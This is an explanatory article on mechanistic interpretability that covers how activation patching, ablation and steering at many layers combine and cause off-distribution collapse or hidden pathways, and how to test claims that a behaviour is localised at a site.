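# Editing activations at many sites at once: off-distribution collapse and the testing of localisation claims

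## Activation interventions and what a localisation claim says

In an activation intervention, a researcher changes a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processes an input. These interventions are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers use them to find which part of a model produces a given behaviour, such as where a language model retrieves the city a landmark is in or where a refusal begins. They change one part, leave the rest alone, and look at the output.

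Activation edits are weaker evidence for a localisation claim when they cover much of the model. Suppose an experimenter edits twenty layers in the same run. Neither a change in the behaviour nor a general breakdown would show where the behaviour came from. If the behaviour changes, one of those layers may be responsible, or several together, or none in particular, since so broad an edit might have changed the behaviour wherever the model produced it. If the model breaks down and prints one word over and over, the edit has removed the behaviour along with everything else.

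### The transformer and its sites

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which applies a nonlinear function at each position separately.

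Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. In simplified notation, the update that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ−1) is the stream that enters the layer, a(ℓ) is the summed output of its attention heads, and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP, which takes h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) as input. The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. So the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be the next one.

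A site is a named place in the network where a researcher can read or change activations, such as a layer's residual stream at one token, an attention head's output or an MLP's output. Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit at one site alters the input of every later layer, and information can travel around any single head or MLP. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes this second point central to its analysis. Editing one head leaves the rest of the stream as it was, and later layers combine it with the head's edited output.

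A single-site intervention changes one site per run, while a joint intervention changes several in the same run, and their results can differ. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that experiments on one site at a time generally cannot establish whether a change at one head would still move the output by the same amount if an earlier head had also changed.

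### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation the same site had in another run, usually on a different prompt.

Ablation removes an activation, or its component along one direction, to see what depends on it. The bluntest form overwrites the activation with zeros. Another substitutes the average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Directional ablation is narrower. Given an activation x and a direction r of length 1, the experimenter replaces x with

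x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component along r and is otherwise the same as x.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation,

x + αv

where α sets the strength. A common way to obtain v is to average a site's activations over prompts that elicit the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

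Directional ablation at one site can change an activation only by removing what was there, whereas α has no upper limit. Too large an α makes the activation off-distribution, meaning outside the range of activations the network produces on natural inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) formalises this as a vector outside the set of natural activations for the class the intervention targets. Such a vector may activate a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on natural inputs. It may also cause collapse, a general breakdown of the output into repetition, incoherence or the loss of unrelated abilities. Patching offers some protection because each inserted activation occurred in a real run, but its combination with the rest of the new run may never occur naturally.

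### One patching experiment

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment needs a readout, a number that measures an intervention's effect. A common choice here is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The numbers below are invented.

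In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations. The logit difference is +4, which clearly favours Paris. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the difference is −2. In the patched run, the experimenter gives the model the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one site, such as the MLP output of layer 15 at the last token of the landmark's name, with the one stored from the clean run. Everything after that site runs normally. The difference is now +2.5, so the model answers "Paris" to a question about the Colosseum.

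To compare sites and prompts, researchers convert the result into a normalised recovery:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean readout. Barez and colleagues note that values can exceed 1 or fall below 0 in practice, and that the ratio becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted readouts are close.

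Intermediate recovery values also need careful interpretation because an edit can produce them just by destroying information. Suppose an edit only erases all information about the landmark, so that "Paris" and "Rome" end up with equal logits. The logit difference is then 0, and the recovery is (0 + 2) / 6, or one third, although the edit has supplied no information about the Eiffel Tower.

Which layers appear important can also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Instead of swapping the landmark, some early work added random noise to the vectors of the landmark's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. They suspected that noise pushes the model off-distribution and breaks its normal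 mechanisms, though they called their evidence tentative.

Behaviours that span several tokens need a proxy measure. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) scores refusal as the margin between the logits of first tokens that open a refusal ("Sorry", "Unfortunately") and those that open a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). The proxy fits Qwen2.5-Omni well, since all 300 recorded refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". It would need to be checked again for a model that opens its responses differently.

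### Necessity, sufficiency and decodability

A site is necessary for a behaviour if removing its activation destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring its activation brings the behaviour back in a run that had lost it. The Eiffel Tower experiment tests sufficiency by restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. To test necessity, the experimenter uses noising, which here means inserting the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether "Paris" disappears.

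The two tests can disagree completely, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose two heads each carry the landmark's identity and later layers need only one of them. Restoring either head brings the answer back, but removing either one changes nothing, so each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. If later layers need both heads, each is necessary but not sufficient. Real models contain both arrangements, and some also have self-repair, in which later layers restore what an intervention removed.

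How closely noising and denoising agree depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models once by each method. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings for GPT-2 small had a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, where the paired prompts differ more, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.10, so neither ranking would have been much use for predicting the other.

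A localisation claim can reasonably cover only the property that the experiment tested. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which transplants activations to study how language models infer causal direction, limits its conclusion to sufficiency and states that the data do not settle necessity.

Decodability is weaker than either. A property is decodable at a site if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the site's activations, can predict it. Probing involves no intervention, so a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good probe for refusal shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

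Two papers have measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probing recovers which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models it covers, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found often had only weak control over the model's word predictions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. They ablated different sets of features while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe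 was sensitive to flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving well-formed true-or-false answers, so collapse does not explain the flips.

### Dependence and origin

A strong causal effect at a site shows that the readout depends on that site, but not that the model computes the behaviour there. For example, patching the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer gives a recovery of exactly 1 for every next-token readout, because the logits are a function of that vector alone. This does not show that the model looks up landmarks there.

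Heimersheim and Nanda give a less extreme case, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces a high logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring the neuron's clean output restores the answer, but restoring only the head's output does not, because the neuron also depends on the word "Peace". The experiment singles out the neuron, even though the neuron's clean output already contains the result of the head's work. In general, a clean activation from a late site includes the effects of every earlier layer that fed it.

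Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to find where a behaviour originates by moving parameters instead of activations. They took a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions, copied the trained weights of one head or neuron at a time into the base model, and measured how much of an internal direction associated with instruction following this recovered. The results pointed to components in shallow layers as candidate sources, with heads in the middle layers gathering and routing what those sources supply. The method can find only what differs between the two versions.

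### A localisation claim that can fail

A localisation claim holds that a behaviour depends more on a particular site than on comparable sites. A recovery of 0.75 at the layer 15 MLP output is not enough to support such a claim. The experimenter must also apply the same intervention, with the same strength and readout, to other MLP outputs and find a clearly smaller effect. The claim passes this test if the other outputs score 0.05 and fails if they score 0.7, even though layer 15 scores 0.75 in both cases. For a claim about a set of sites, Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random sets of the same size, which is the simplest matched control.

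For years many studies skipped this step. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) observed that researchers often confirmed a localisation by editing the model at the suggested place and checking that its behaviour changed, which does not establish that the place is better than any other. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran the missing comparison on an older model, Alpaca-7B. Following an earlier method, they chose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads where a probe best separated true from false answers. Steering at these heads made the model more truthful, and steering at 16 random heads did much less. They then used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but random heads often did too. Of 24 single heads drawn at random,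 five were enough on their own, and none of the five had stood out under the probe.

This result shows that we cannot infer that a behaviour is located at a site from the fact that editing there works, and that the conclusion about location can change with the kind of edit. Truthfulness could still have a location in Alpaca-7B, because a trained edit can work at a head by adding something the head never carried before.

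"Clearly smaller" also needs a numerical threshold, preferably one the experimenter fixes beforehand. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests an intervention that hides parts of the input from one another, first in all layers and then in one third of the layers at a time. The paper calls an effect localised if one third yields at least half of the full gain and each of the others yields less than a quarter. In the smaller of two models, the thirds yielded 39.4, 7.2 and 0.2 points against 44.2 for all layers, which meets the definition. In the larger model, they yielded 43.7, 4.3 and 0.5 against 89.3. The first third fell one point short of half, so the paper labelled the effect "distributed". It uses both labels to describe how a model responds to the intervention, not where the unmodified model's failure originates. The three separate gains in the larger model add up to only 48.5 points,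 and the other 40.8 appeared only when the intervention covered all layers at once.

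## How edits at several layers combine

As that last example shows, the effects of edits at different layers need not be additive, and how they combine depends on the operation. Added vectors accumulate in the residual stream. Patching the stream at a later layer can erase an earlier patch, and ablating the same direction again removes only what the layers in between have written back along it.

### Added vectors accumulate

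Suppose an experimenter steers a model with L layers by adding αv(ℓ) to the residual stream after each layer ℓ in a set S. The final stream is then

h(L) = h(0) + Σ F(ℓ) + α Σ v(ℓ)

where h(0) is the original token vector and F(ℓ) = a(ℓ) + m(ℓ) is everything that layer ℓ writes. The first sum runs over all layers and the second only over the edited ones. The edits appear directly in the second sum, but they also change F at every later layer, because those layers now compute on a different input. This response can enlarge the shift or cancel part of it, and no simple formula predicts it.

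The direct part is easy to calculate. The same vector at k layers shifts the stream by k times one dose. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the shift is only √k doses, so nine layers give three doses instead of nine. Most cases lie in between. For equally long vectors with an average cosine similarity of c (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles, −1 for opposite directions), the shift in doses is

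√(k + k(k − 1)c)

Real steering vectors for one behaviour tend to point in similar directions. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) found that vectors from the middle layers, where steering worked best, had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.61 in Aya-Expanse-8B. If those vectors were equally long, adding three of them would shift the residual stream by about 2.6 times the length of one, and adding five would shift it by a little over 4 times that length.

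The effective size of a dose also depends on the length of the activation it is added to. Dang and Ngo (*Selective Steering*, 2026) observed that activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grow rapidly in length in the early layers, level off in the middle and grow steeply again near the output. A vector of fixed length therefore disturbs the activations more in early layers than in late ones.

### Counting the same difference twice

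Experimenters usually compute a separate steering vector for each layer by subtracting the average activation on one class of prompts from the average on another. The difference at layer 10 already includes what layers 1 to 9 contributed.

Suppose the natural difference at layer ℓ is ℓ·u, so it reaches 10u at layer 10. If an experimenter adds each layer's full difference at layers 1 to 10, the total added is u + 2u + … + 10u = 55u, which is five and a half times the natural difference at layer 10.

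One correction is to add only each layer's increment, which is the difference at that layer minus the difference at the layer before. Ten increments of u give the correct total of 10u if later layers do not respond to the edits. But the natural difference may have grown because later layers respond to it. Suppose each layer from 2 to 10 writes one u whenever it receives any difference of this kind. Adding u at layer 1 alone then produces 10u by layer 10, and adding the increment at all ten layers produces 19u. If each layer instead responds in proportion to the difference it receives, the ten increments produce about 29u.

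Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, tested the version that adds the full difference everywhere. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard method of steering with a difference of averages, to make four open models produce less toxic text. They compared steering a single middle layer with steering all layers, both at strength 1. The table shows two measures of unintended damage. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, here Wikipedia sentences, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

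| Model | Perplexity: unsteered | One layer | All layers | MMLU (%): unsteered | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 13.7 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.8 | 14.9 | 23.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 8.5 | 8.7 | over 1,000 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 48.6 |

Steering one layer did little damage but also did little to reduce toxicity. Steering all layers cut the share of toxic completions in DeepSeek-7B from 4.3% to 0.07% on one set of prompts, but it also pushed perplexity above 1,000. A model with perplexity that high produces noise, which is rarely toxic, so the drop does not count as a success. Double counting probably contributed to the damage, although the experiment did not test adding only the increments.

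### Patches can overwrite each other

Patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it, so patches at several layers do not accumulate the way added vectors do. Patching the whole residual stream after layer 10, at every token position, makes the rest of the run identical to the run that supplied the activations, because later layers have no other input. A second patch from the same run after layer 20 has no effect, because it replaces each vector with an identical one.

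Experimenters more often patch a single position. Suppose they patch the last token's stream after layer 10 and again after layer 20. Between the two patches, the model updates the patched vector with information from the other tokens, which still belong to the original prompt. The second patch overwrites the result. In a model that generates text from left to right, earlier tokens can't read from the last one, so the first patch has no effect on the next-token prediction. Patching the last token's stream at every layer from 1 to 20 therefore gives the same next-token prediction as patching it at layer 20 alone.

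The earlier patch can still matter when the model generates more text, because attention heads in layers 11 to 20 of later tokens read information stored at the patched position, which reflects the first patch. The same is true within one forward pass if the patched token is not the last one. If the experimenter patches the landmark's name after layers 10 and 20, heads in between can carry information from the first patch to later tokens before the second patch replaces it.

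Patches of head or MLP outputs do not overwrite each other, since each replaces a different term in the residual stream's sum, but a later patch blocks any effect that an earlier one has through the patched component. Suppose that patching head A raises the logit difference by 1 directly and by another 1.5 through a later head B. Patching B alone raises it by 2, which includes the 1.5 that depends on A. The two single-site effects, 2.5 and 2, add up to 4.5, but the joint patch raises the logit difference by only 3. Because the joint patch fixes B's output, B no longer responds to A, and the 1.5 counts once instead of twice. The same is true of ablations that replace a head's whole output with zeros or an average.

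### Ablating one direction or several

Directional ablation with a fixed direction r removes the activation's entire component along r, so repeating it immediately does nothing. Repeating it at a later layer removes only what heads and MLPs have written along r since the previous edit. Immediately after the last edit, the component along r is zero, however many layers the experimenter edits. The number of edits matters because it determines which layers have to compute without that component.

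Directions fitted separately at each layer do not have this limit. In the earlier example, ablating r₁ = (1, 0) turned x = (3, 4) into (0, 4). Suppose the next layer adds nothing to the activation but has its own direction, r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Ablating r₂ turns (0, 4) into (−1.92, 1.44). The two ablations shrink the activation's length from 5 to 4 and then to 2.4. The second also partly undoes the first, because the activation again has a component along r₁, now with the opposite sign. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, k different directions can remove information from up to k dimensions.

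An experimenter can avoid this by using the same direction at every layer. Dang and Ngo, who rotate activations instead of ablating them, compute a candidate direction at each layer and keep the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others.

### Edits fitted on an unedited model

Researchers usually fit steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on unedited runs of the model. But an edit at layer 10 changes the activations that reach layer 20, making them unlike the fitting data. A steering vector at layer 20 may then correct a difference that the first edit has already corrected, and an autoencoder there may reconstruct the activations badly.

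One remedy is to fit the edits in forward order. The researcher fits the edit for the first layer, runs the model with that edit active, fits the second layer's edit on the resulting activations, and repeats this for each later layer. This would prevent the overshooting in the example with u. If layer 2 already writes its share in response to the first edit, no difference remains there to correct, so the second edit is zero.

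Lin-AcT, an earlier steering method, fits its edits layer by layer in forward order. For each neuron, it fits a scale and a shift that make the neuron's values on one class of prompts, such as toxic ones, resemble its values on another. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that fitting in this order solves only part of the problem, because Lin-AcT still ignores how each layer's edit affects later layers. Their method, LinEAS, uses the same kind of scale and shift but fits the edits at all layers jointly. It runs toxic prompts through the model with every edit active, compares each neuron's distribution of values with its distribution on non-toxic prompts in the unedited model, and adjusts the edits to reduce the sum of these differences.

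The gain from joint training varied by model. Both methods were fitted on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and tested on prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Gemma-2-2B gave toxic completions 13.4% of the time without steering, 7.8% with Lin-AcT and 4.0% with LinEAS, with slightly higher perplexity (15.5 against 14.8). In DeepSeek-7B the rates were 18.6%, 11.1% and 12.1%, so joint training brought no improvement over Lin-AcT. Each method also edited the type of site where it worked best, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training.

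The two methods differed more when Rodríguez and colleagues stacked edits for two concepts, such as "night" and "football", at every edited layer of Gemma-2-2B. Used alone, an edit put its concept into 82% of generated sentences with Lin-AcT and 73% with LinEAS. With two edits stacked, both concepts appeared in the same sentence 1.3% of the time with Lin-AcT and 16% with LinEAS. A penalty that left more neurons unedited raised the LinEAS figure to 19%, slightly above the 17% achieved by asking for both concepts in the prompt. The researchers had fitted each edit without the other present, so even jointly trained edits were applied to activations unlike those used to fit them.

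Editing most neurons may also be unnecessary. In Qwen-7B, a version of LinEAS that edited about 1% of the available neurons reduced toxicity about as much as one that edited nearly all of them, and it worsened perplexity and MMLU scores less.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, address the same drift in sparse autoencoders. Researchers sometimes replace the residual stream at several layers with autoencoder reconstructions, to test whether the learned features capture what the model needs. Each reconstruction contains an error, and the network carries that error to the next autoencoder. To remove it, the authors first fit a linear prediction of the later activation h₂ from the earlier one, h₂ ≈ Ah₁ + c. They then train the second autoencoder only on what the prediction misses,

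r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

During an intervention, the prediction starts from the reconstructed activation h₁ + e, where e is the error. If the network turns e into Ae by the time it reaches the later layer, the second autoencoder receives

(h₂ + Ae) − (A(h₁ + e) + c) = r

which is the input it would have had without the error. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, since A describes how natural variation passes between the layers, and reconstruction errors may pass differently.

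Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B at once. Ordinary autoencoders raised the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token, by 1.59 to 2.37, while the residualised ones raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. Perplexity therefore rose by a factor of five to eleven with the ordinary autoencoders and two to three with the residualised ones. When the residualised autoencoders received activations from an unedited run, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, so nearly all the remaining damage came from altered inputs.

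Results in Pythia-1.4B, a smaller and older model, were less favourable to residualised autoencoders. They did worse than ordinary ones when each autoencoder could use only 40 features per token, but better at 160. With ordinary autoencoders, replacing all four chosen layers at once did much less damage than the four single-layer replacements added together.

### Layer count and collapse

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of steering vector at the same layers, increasing the number of layers from one to four. The first was the ordinary CAA vector. To build the second, they looked for pairs of sparse-autoencoder features in neighbouring layers that were active on the same prompts and whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.10. They kept the pairs that occurred more often on prompts with the target behaviour and averaged their directions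 into one vector per layer.

Both kinds of vector were meant to make text less toxic. In Gemma-2-2B, CAA multiplied perplexity by 1.31 when applied at one layer, and by 2.67, 3.83 and 6.37 at two, three and four layers. The toxicity score fell by 0.101 in every case, so the extra layers raised perplexity without reducing toxicity further. With the CircuitSteer vectors, perplexity stayed between 0.75 and 0.97 times its original value, and the reduction in toxicity grew from 0.040 to 0.086.

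The same rise did not occur in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where CAA's perplexity ratio went from 0.29 at one layer to 0.72 at four and never reached 1. A low ratio can also be bad, because repetitive text is easy to predict, and Saadatinia and colleagues treat values near zero as a sign of collapse. Their own vectors gave ratios of 0.06 to 0.10 in this model, which makes the Llama results hard to interpret.

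The paper attributes the advantage in Gemma to the alignment of directions between layers. Its ablations support this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but not for toxicity. Dropping the alignment requirement pushed perplexity outside the accepted range when the target was sycophancy. When the target was toxicity, the vectors reduced it slightly more than with the requirement, with no rise in perplexity. The size of the edit may also explain part of the difference from CAA. Both methods used the same coefficient, but CAA's difference between class averages can have a very different length from an average of feature directions.

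Editing more layers can also help. In Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from 2026, CAA at several layers lowered the toxicity score by 0.417 at the strongest setting, against 0.209 at a single layer. CircuitSteer lowered it by 0.451. Saadatinia and colleagues report perplexity in that test only for CircuitSteer, so the effect of multi-layer CAA on perplexity is unknown.

Dang and Ngo rotated activations, which leaves their length unchanged, and varied the layers at which they did so. By the two measures they consider reliable, rotating at every layer worked less well in all three models they compared than rotating only at layers where the two classes' averages lie on opposite sides of zero along the chosen direction. They give no perplexity figures for this comparison. Their evidence that steering everywhere garbles text comes from other methods, which also change the length of activations.

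Nelwan and Wicaksono give the best evidence on how layer count interacts with dose and model. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about personality and attitudes, using several rules to choose up to five layers. They counted a severe failure when the perplexity of the model's written explanation rose by more than 100. On questions about one trait, a desire to create allies, Llama had 30 severe failures when three layers were steered, each at full dose, 261 with four layers and 624 with five. These made up 97% of all severe failures in the test set, so the steep rise is evidence about only one trait in one model.

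Reducing the dose removed most of the damage. Full-dose edits at the four layers with the largest average individual effects raised Llama's perplexity by 143 on average over six traits and lowered the probability of the intended answer by 4 percentage points. Dividing the dose by √k, where k is the number of edited layers, halves it at four layers. With this smaller dose, perplexity rose by only 3.2 and the probability of the intended answer rose by 10 percentage points. For equally long vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.65, halving the dose reduces the direct shift from about 3.4 full doses to about 1.7.

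The choice of layers also mattered when their number and the dose were fixed. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on each question, and the sets that most favoured the intended answer caused no severe failures. Choosing layers by their average effect also caused errors without collapse. At five layers, this rule turned 249 correct answers into wrong ones and 228 wrong answers into correct ones, across both models. The models still put most of their probability on "yes" or "no" in these cases, so they had reversed their answers but could still respond. The length of the final residual stream did not reveal collapse in Llama, where it stayed flat while the text became repetitive.

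In the cases the authors examined, editing sets of layers that made Llama collapse left Aya largely unaffected. An edit at one layer moved Aya's answer logits about a tenth as much as Llama's, which may explain why Aya resists both steering and collapse, though the authors call this explanation provisional. The number of edited layers is therefore not enough to predict collapse without also knowing the dose at each layer, the directions of the vectors and the model.

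## What off-distribution activations do to the rest of the network

Repetitive or garbled text is the most obvious sign that an intervention has pushed a model off-distribution. But off-distribution activations can also leave the text fluent, and can even produce the answer the experimenter predicted while the later layers compute it in a way they never do on natural inputs. Such a result is worse for a localisation claim than collapse, because the experiment appears to have worked.

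### Mixing two natural activations

Activation patching can produce unnatural activations even though every value it inserts comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple geometric argument for this. Suppose a site has two coordinates, and its natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the centre, one natural point lies on the right edge at (r, 0) and another on the top edge at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc.

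The paper also proves that, in general, patching single coordinates is guaranteed to stay inside the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes does. Any other convex shape, such as a ball or a tilted box, contains at least one pair of activations where patching coordinates from one into the other gives a point outside the shape. Coordinates that rise and fall together produce a tilted shape, so correlation between neurons is enough to cause this problem.

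Patching a whole site can also produce activations outside the natural set, for the same reason. If we write the outputs of all attention heads as one long vector, patching one head replaces some of the vector's coordinates and keeps the rest.

The proof does not show how often the mixtures fall outside the natural distribution, or how far. In the paper's experiments on Llama-based models, three common methods (adding a difference of averages, substituting autoencoder reconstructions and patching a trained subspace) all moved activations further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

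### Harmless changes

Some off-distribution changes have no effect on later computation. If a weight matrix W maps a direction v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h changes nothing downstream, however large v is. The directions that W maps to zero form its null space. The paper extends this idea to any later computation ψ, calling a change v behaviourally null if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every activation x under consideration.

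A change can also be harmless because later layers use only part of the information in a coordinate. Suppose a coordinate affects the output only through its sign, and its value is 2 on one kind of input and 8 on another. A second coordinate is also higher on the second kind. Patching the 2 into a run on the second kind of input creates a pair of values that never otherwise occur together. But 2 and 8 are both positive, so the output stays the same.

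Such changes are harmless only when the claim being tested is about the computation as a whole. For example, if W adds two coordinates, the change (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged but alters both terms, so it could mislead an experimenter who wants to know what one term contributes.

### A hidden pathway, worked in full

The paper's main example is a small circuit that sorts activations with four coordinates into classes A and B. It has three units, and each outputs zero if its input is negative (a ReLU):

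unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Those for class A average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and those for class B average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The experimenter adds this difference to the class B activations, which is the same as steering at strength 1.

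| | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit makes the circuit classify both class B activations as class A, as the experimenter hoped. It works on B₂ through unit 1, which also detects A₁, but on B₁ only through unit 3. Unit 3 is a hidden pathway, since it is zero on all four natural activations. An experimenter who looked only at the score would wrongly count the B₁ result, along with the B₂ result, as evidence of how the circuit normally recognises class A.

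As a check, the paper moves the edited activation to the nearest point among the weighted averages of A₁ and A₂. Unit 3 then stops firing and the score returns to zero, which the paper takes as confirmation that the flip depended on leaving the natural range. The check is less informative than it seems, because it also cancels the flip of B₂, which used an ordinary unit. For both B₁ and B₂, the nearest point is the class A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit scores as zero. Looking at which units fire, as the paper also recommends, does separate the two cases.

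### Dormant changes

A dormant change has no visible effect in the contexts the experimenter tests but alters the output in others. To illustrate this, the paper adds a number c, supplied by the context, and a third class C. The network now picks the largest of three outputs, with ties going to the earlier class:

A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B: 0.25

C: unit 3 + c − 1

For the edited B₁, unit 3 is 0.5, so the outputs are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5. The network answers A when c is at most 0.75, so the edit appears to succeed in those contexts, but it answers C when c is higher. For the four natural activations, unit 3 is zero, and the network answers C only when c exceeds 1.25, or 1.5 for A₂. At c = 1, for example, the network answers C for the edited activation but not for any of the natural ones.

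Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible. The paper recommends that researchers at least test an intervention in several contexts and report how far it moves activations in directions that later layers use.

How much these effects matter depends on the claim. The flip of B₁ supports the claim that adding the difference makes the circuit answer A, at least in the contexts tested, but it is misleading as evidence that the circuit normally separates the classes by the route the edit used. Sometimes an experimenter wants an off-distribution edit, for instance to test whether a direction is null. The paper therefore offers no general list of harmless changes and no method that identifies the harmful ones for every claim.

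### Patching through a dormant direction

An earlier version of the problem arose when researchers began patching single directions within a site instead of the whole site. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed by combining two unrelated directions. One is disconnected: it varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant: it could change the output but stays constant on natural inputs.

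Their toy network copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 3 carries x to the output, unit 1 is disconnected from the output, and unit 2 is dormant because its value is always 0. Suppose the current input is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run with input 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction because unit 1 differs, and the patch splits that difference equally between units 1 and 2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 would give the same output, but here unit 3 still holds its old value.

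An MLP's hidden layer is wider than the residual stream, so the matrix that writes back to the stream must ignore many directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that whenever one part of a model passes information to another through the residual stream, any MLP between them probably contains a direction that appears to carry that information when patched. They studied GPT-2 on a task where each sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and then breaks off just as John hands something over. The model must supply the name of the recipient, "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. DAS found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

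They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem. Dormant directions may also explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer does not store, as earlier work on fact editing found.

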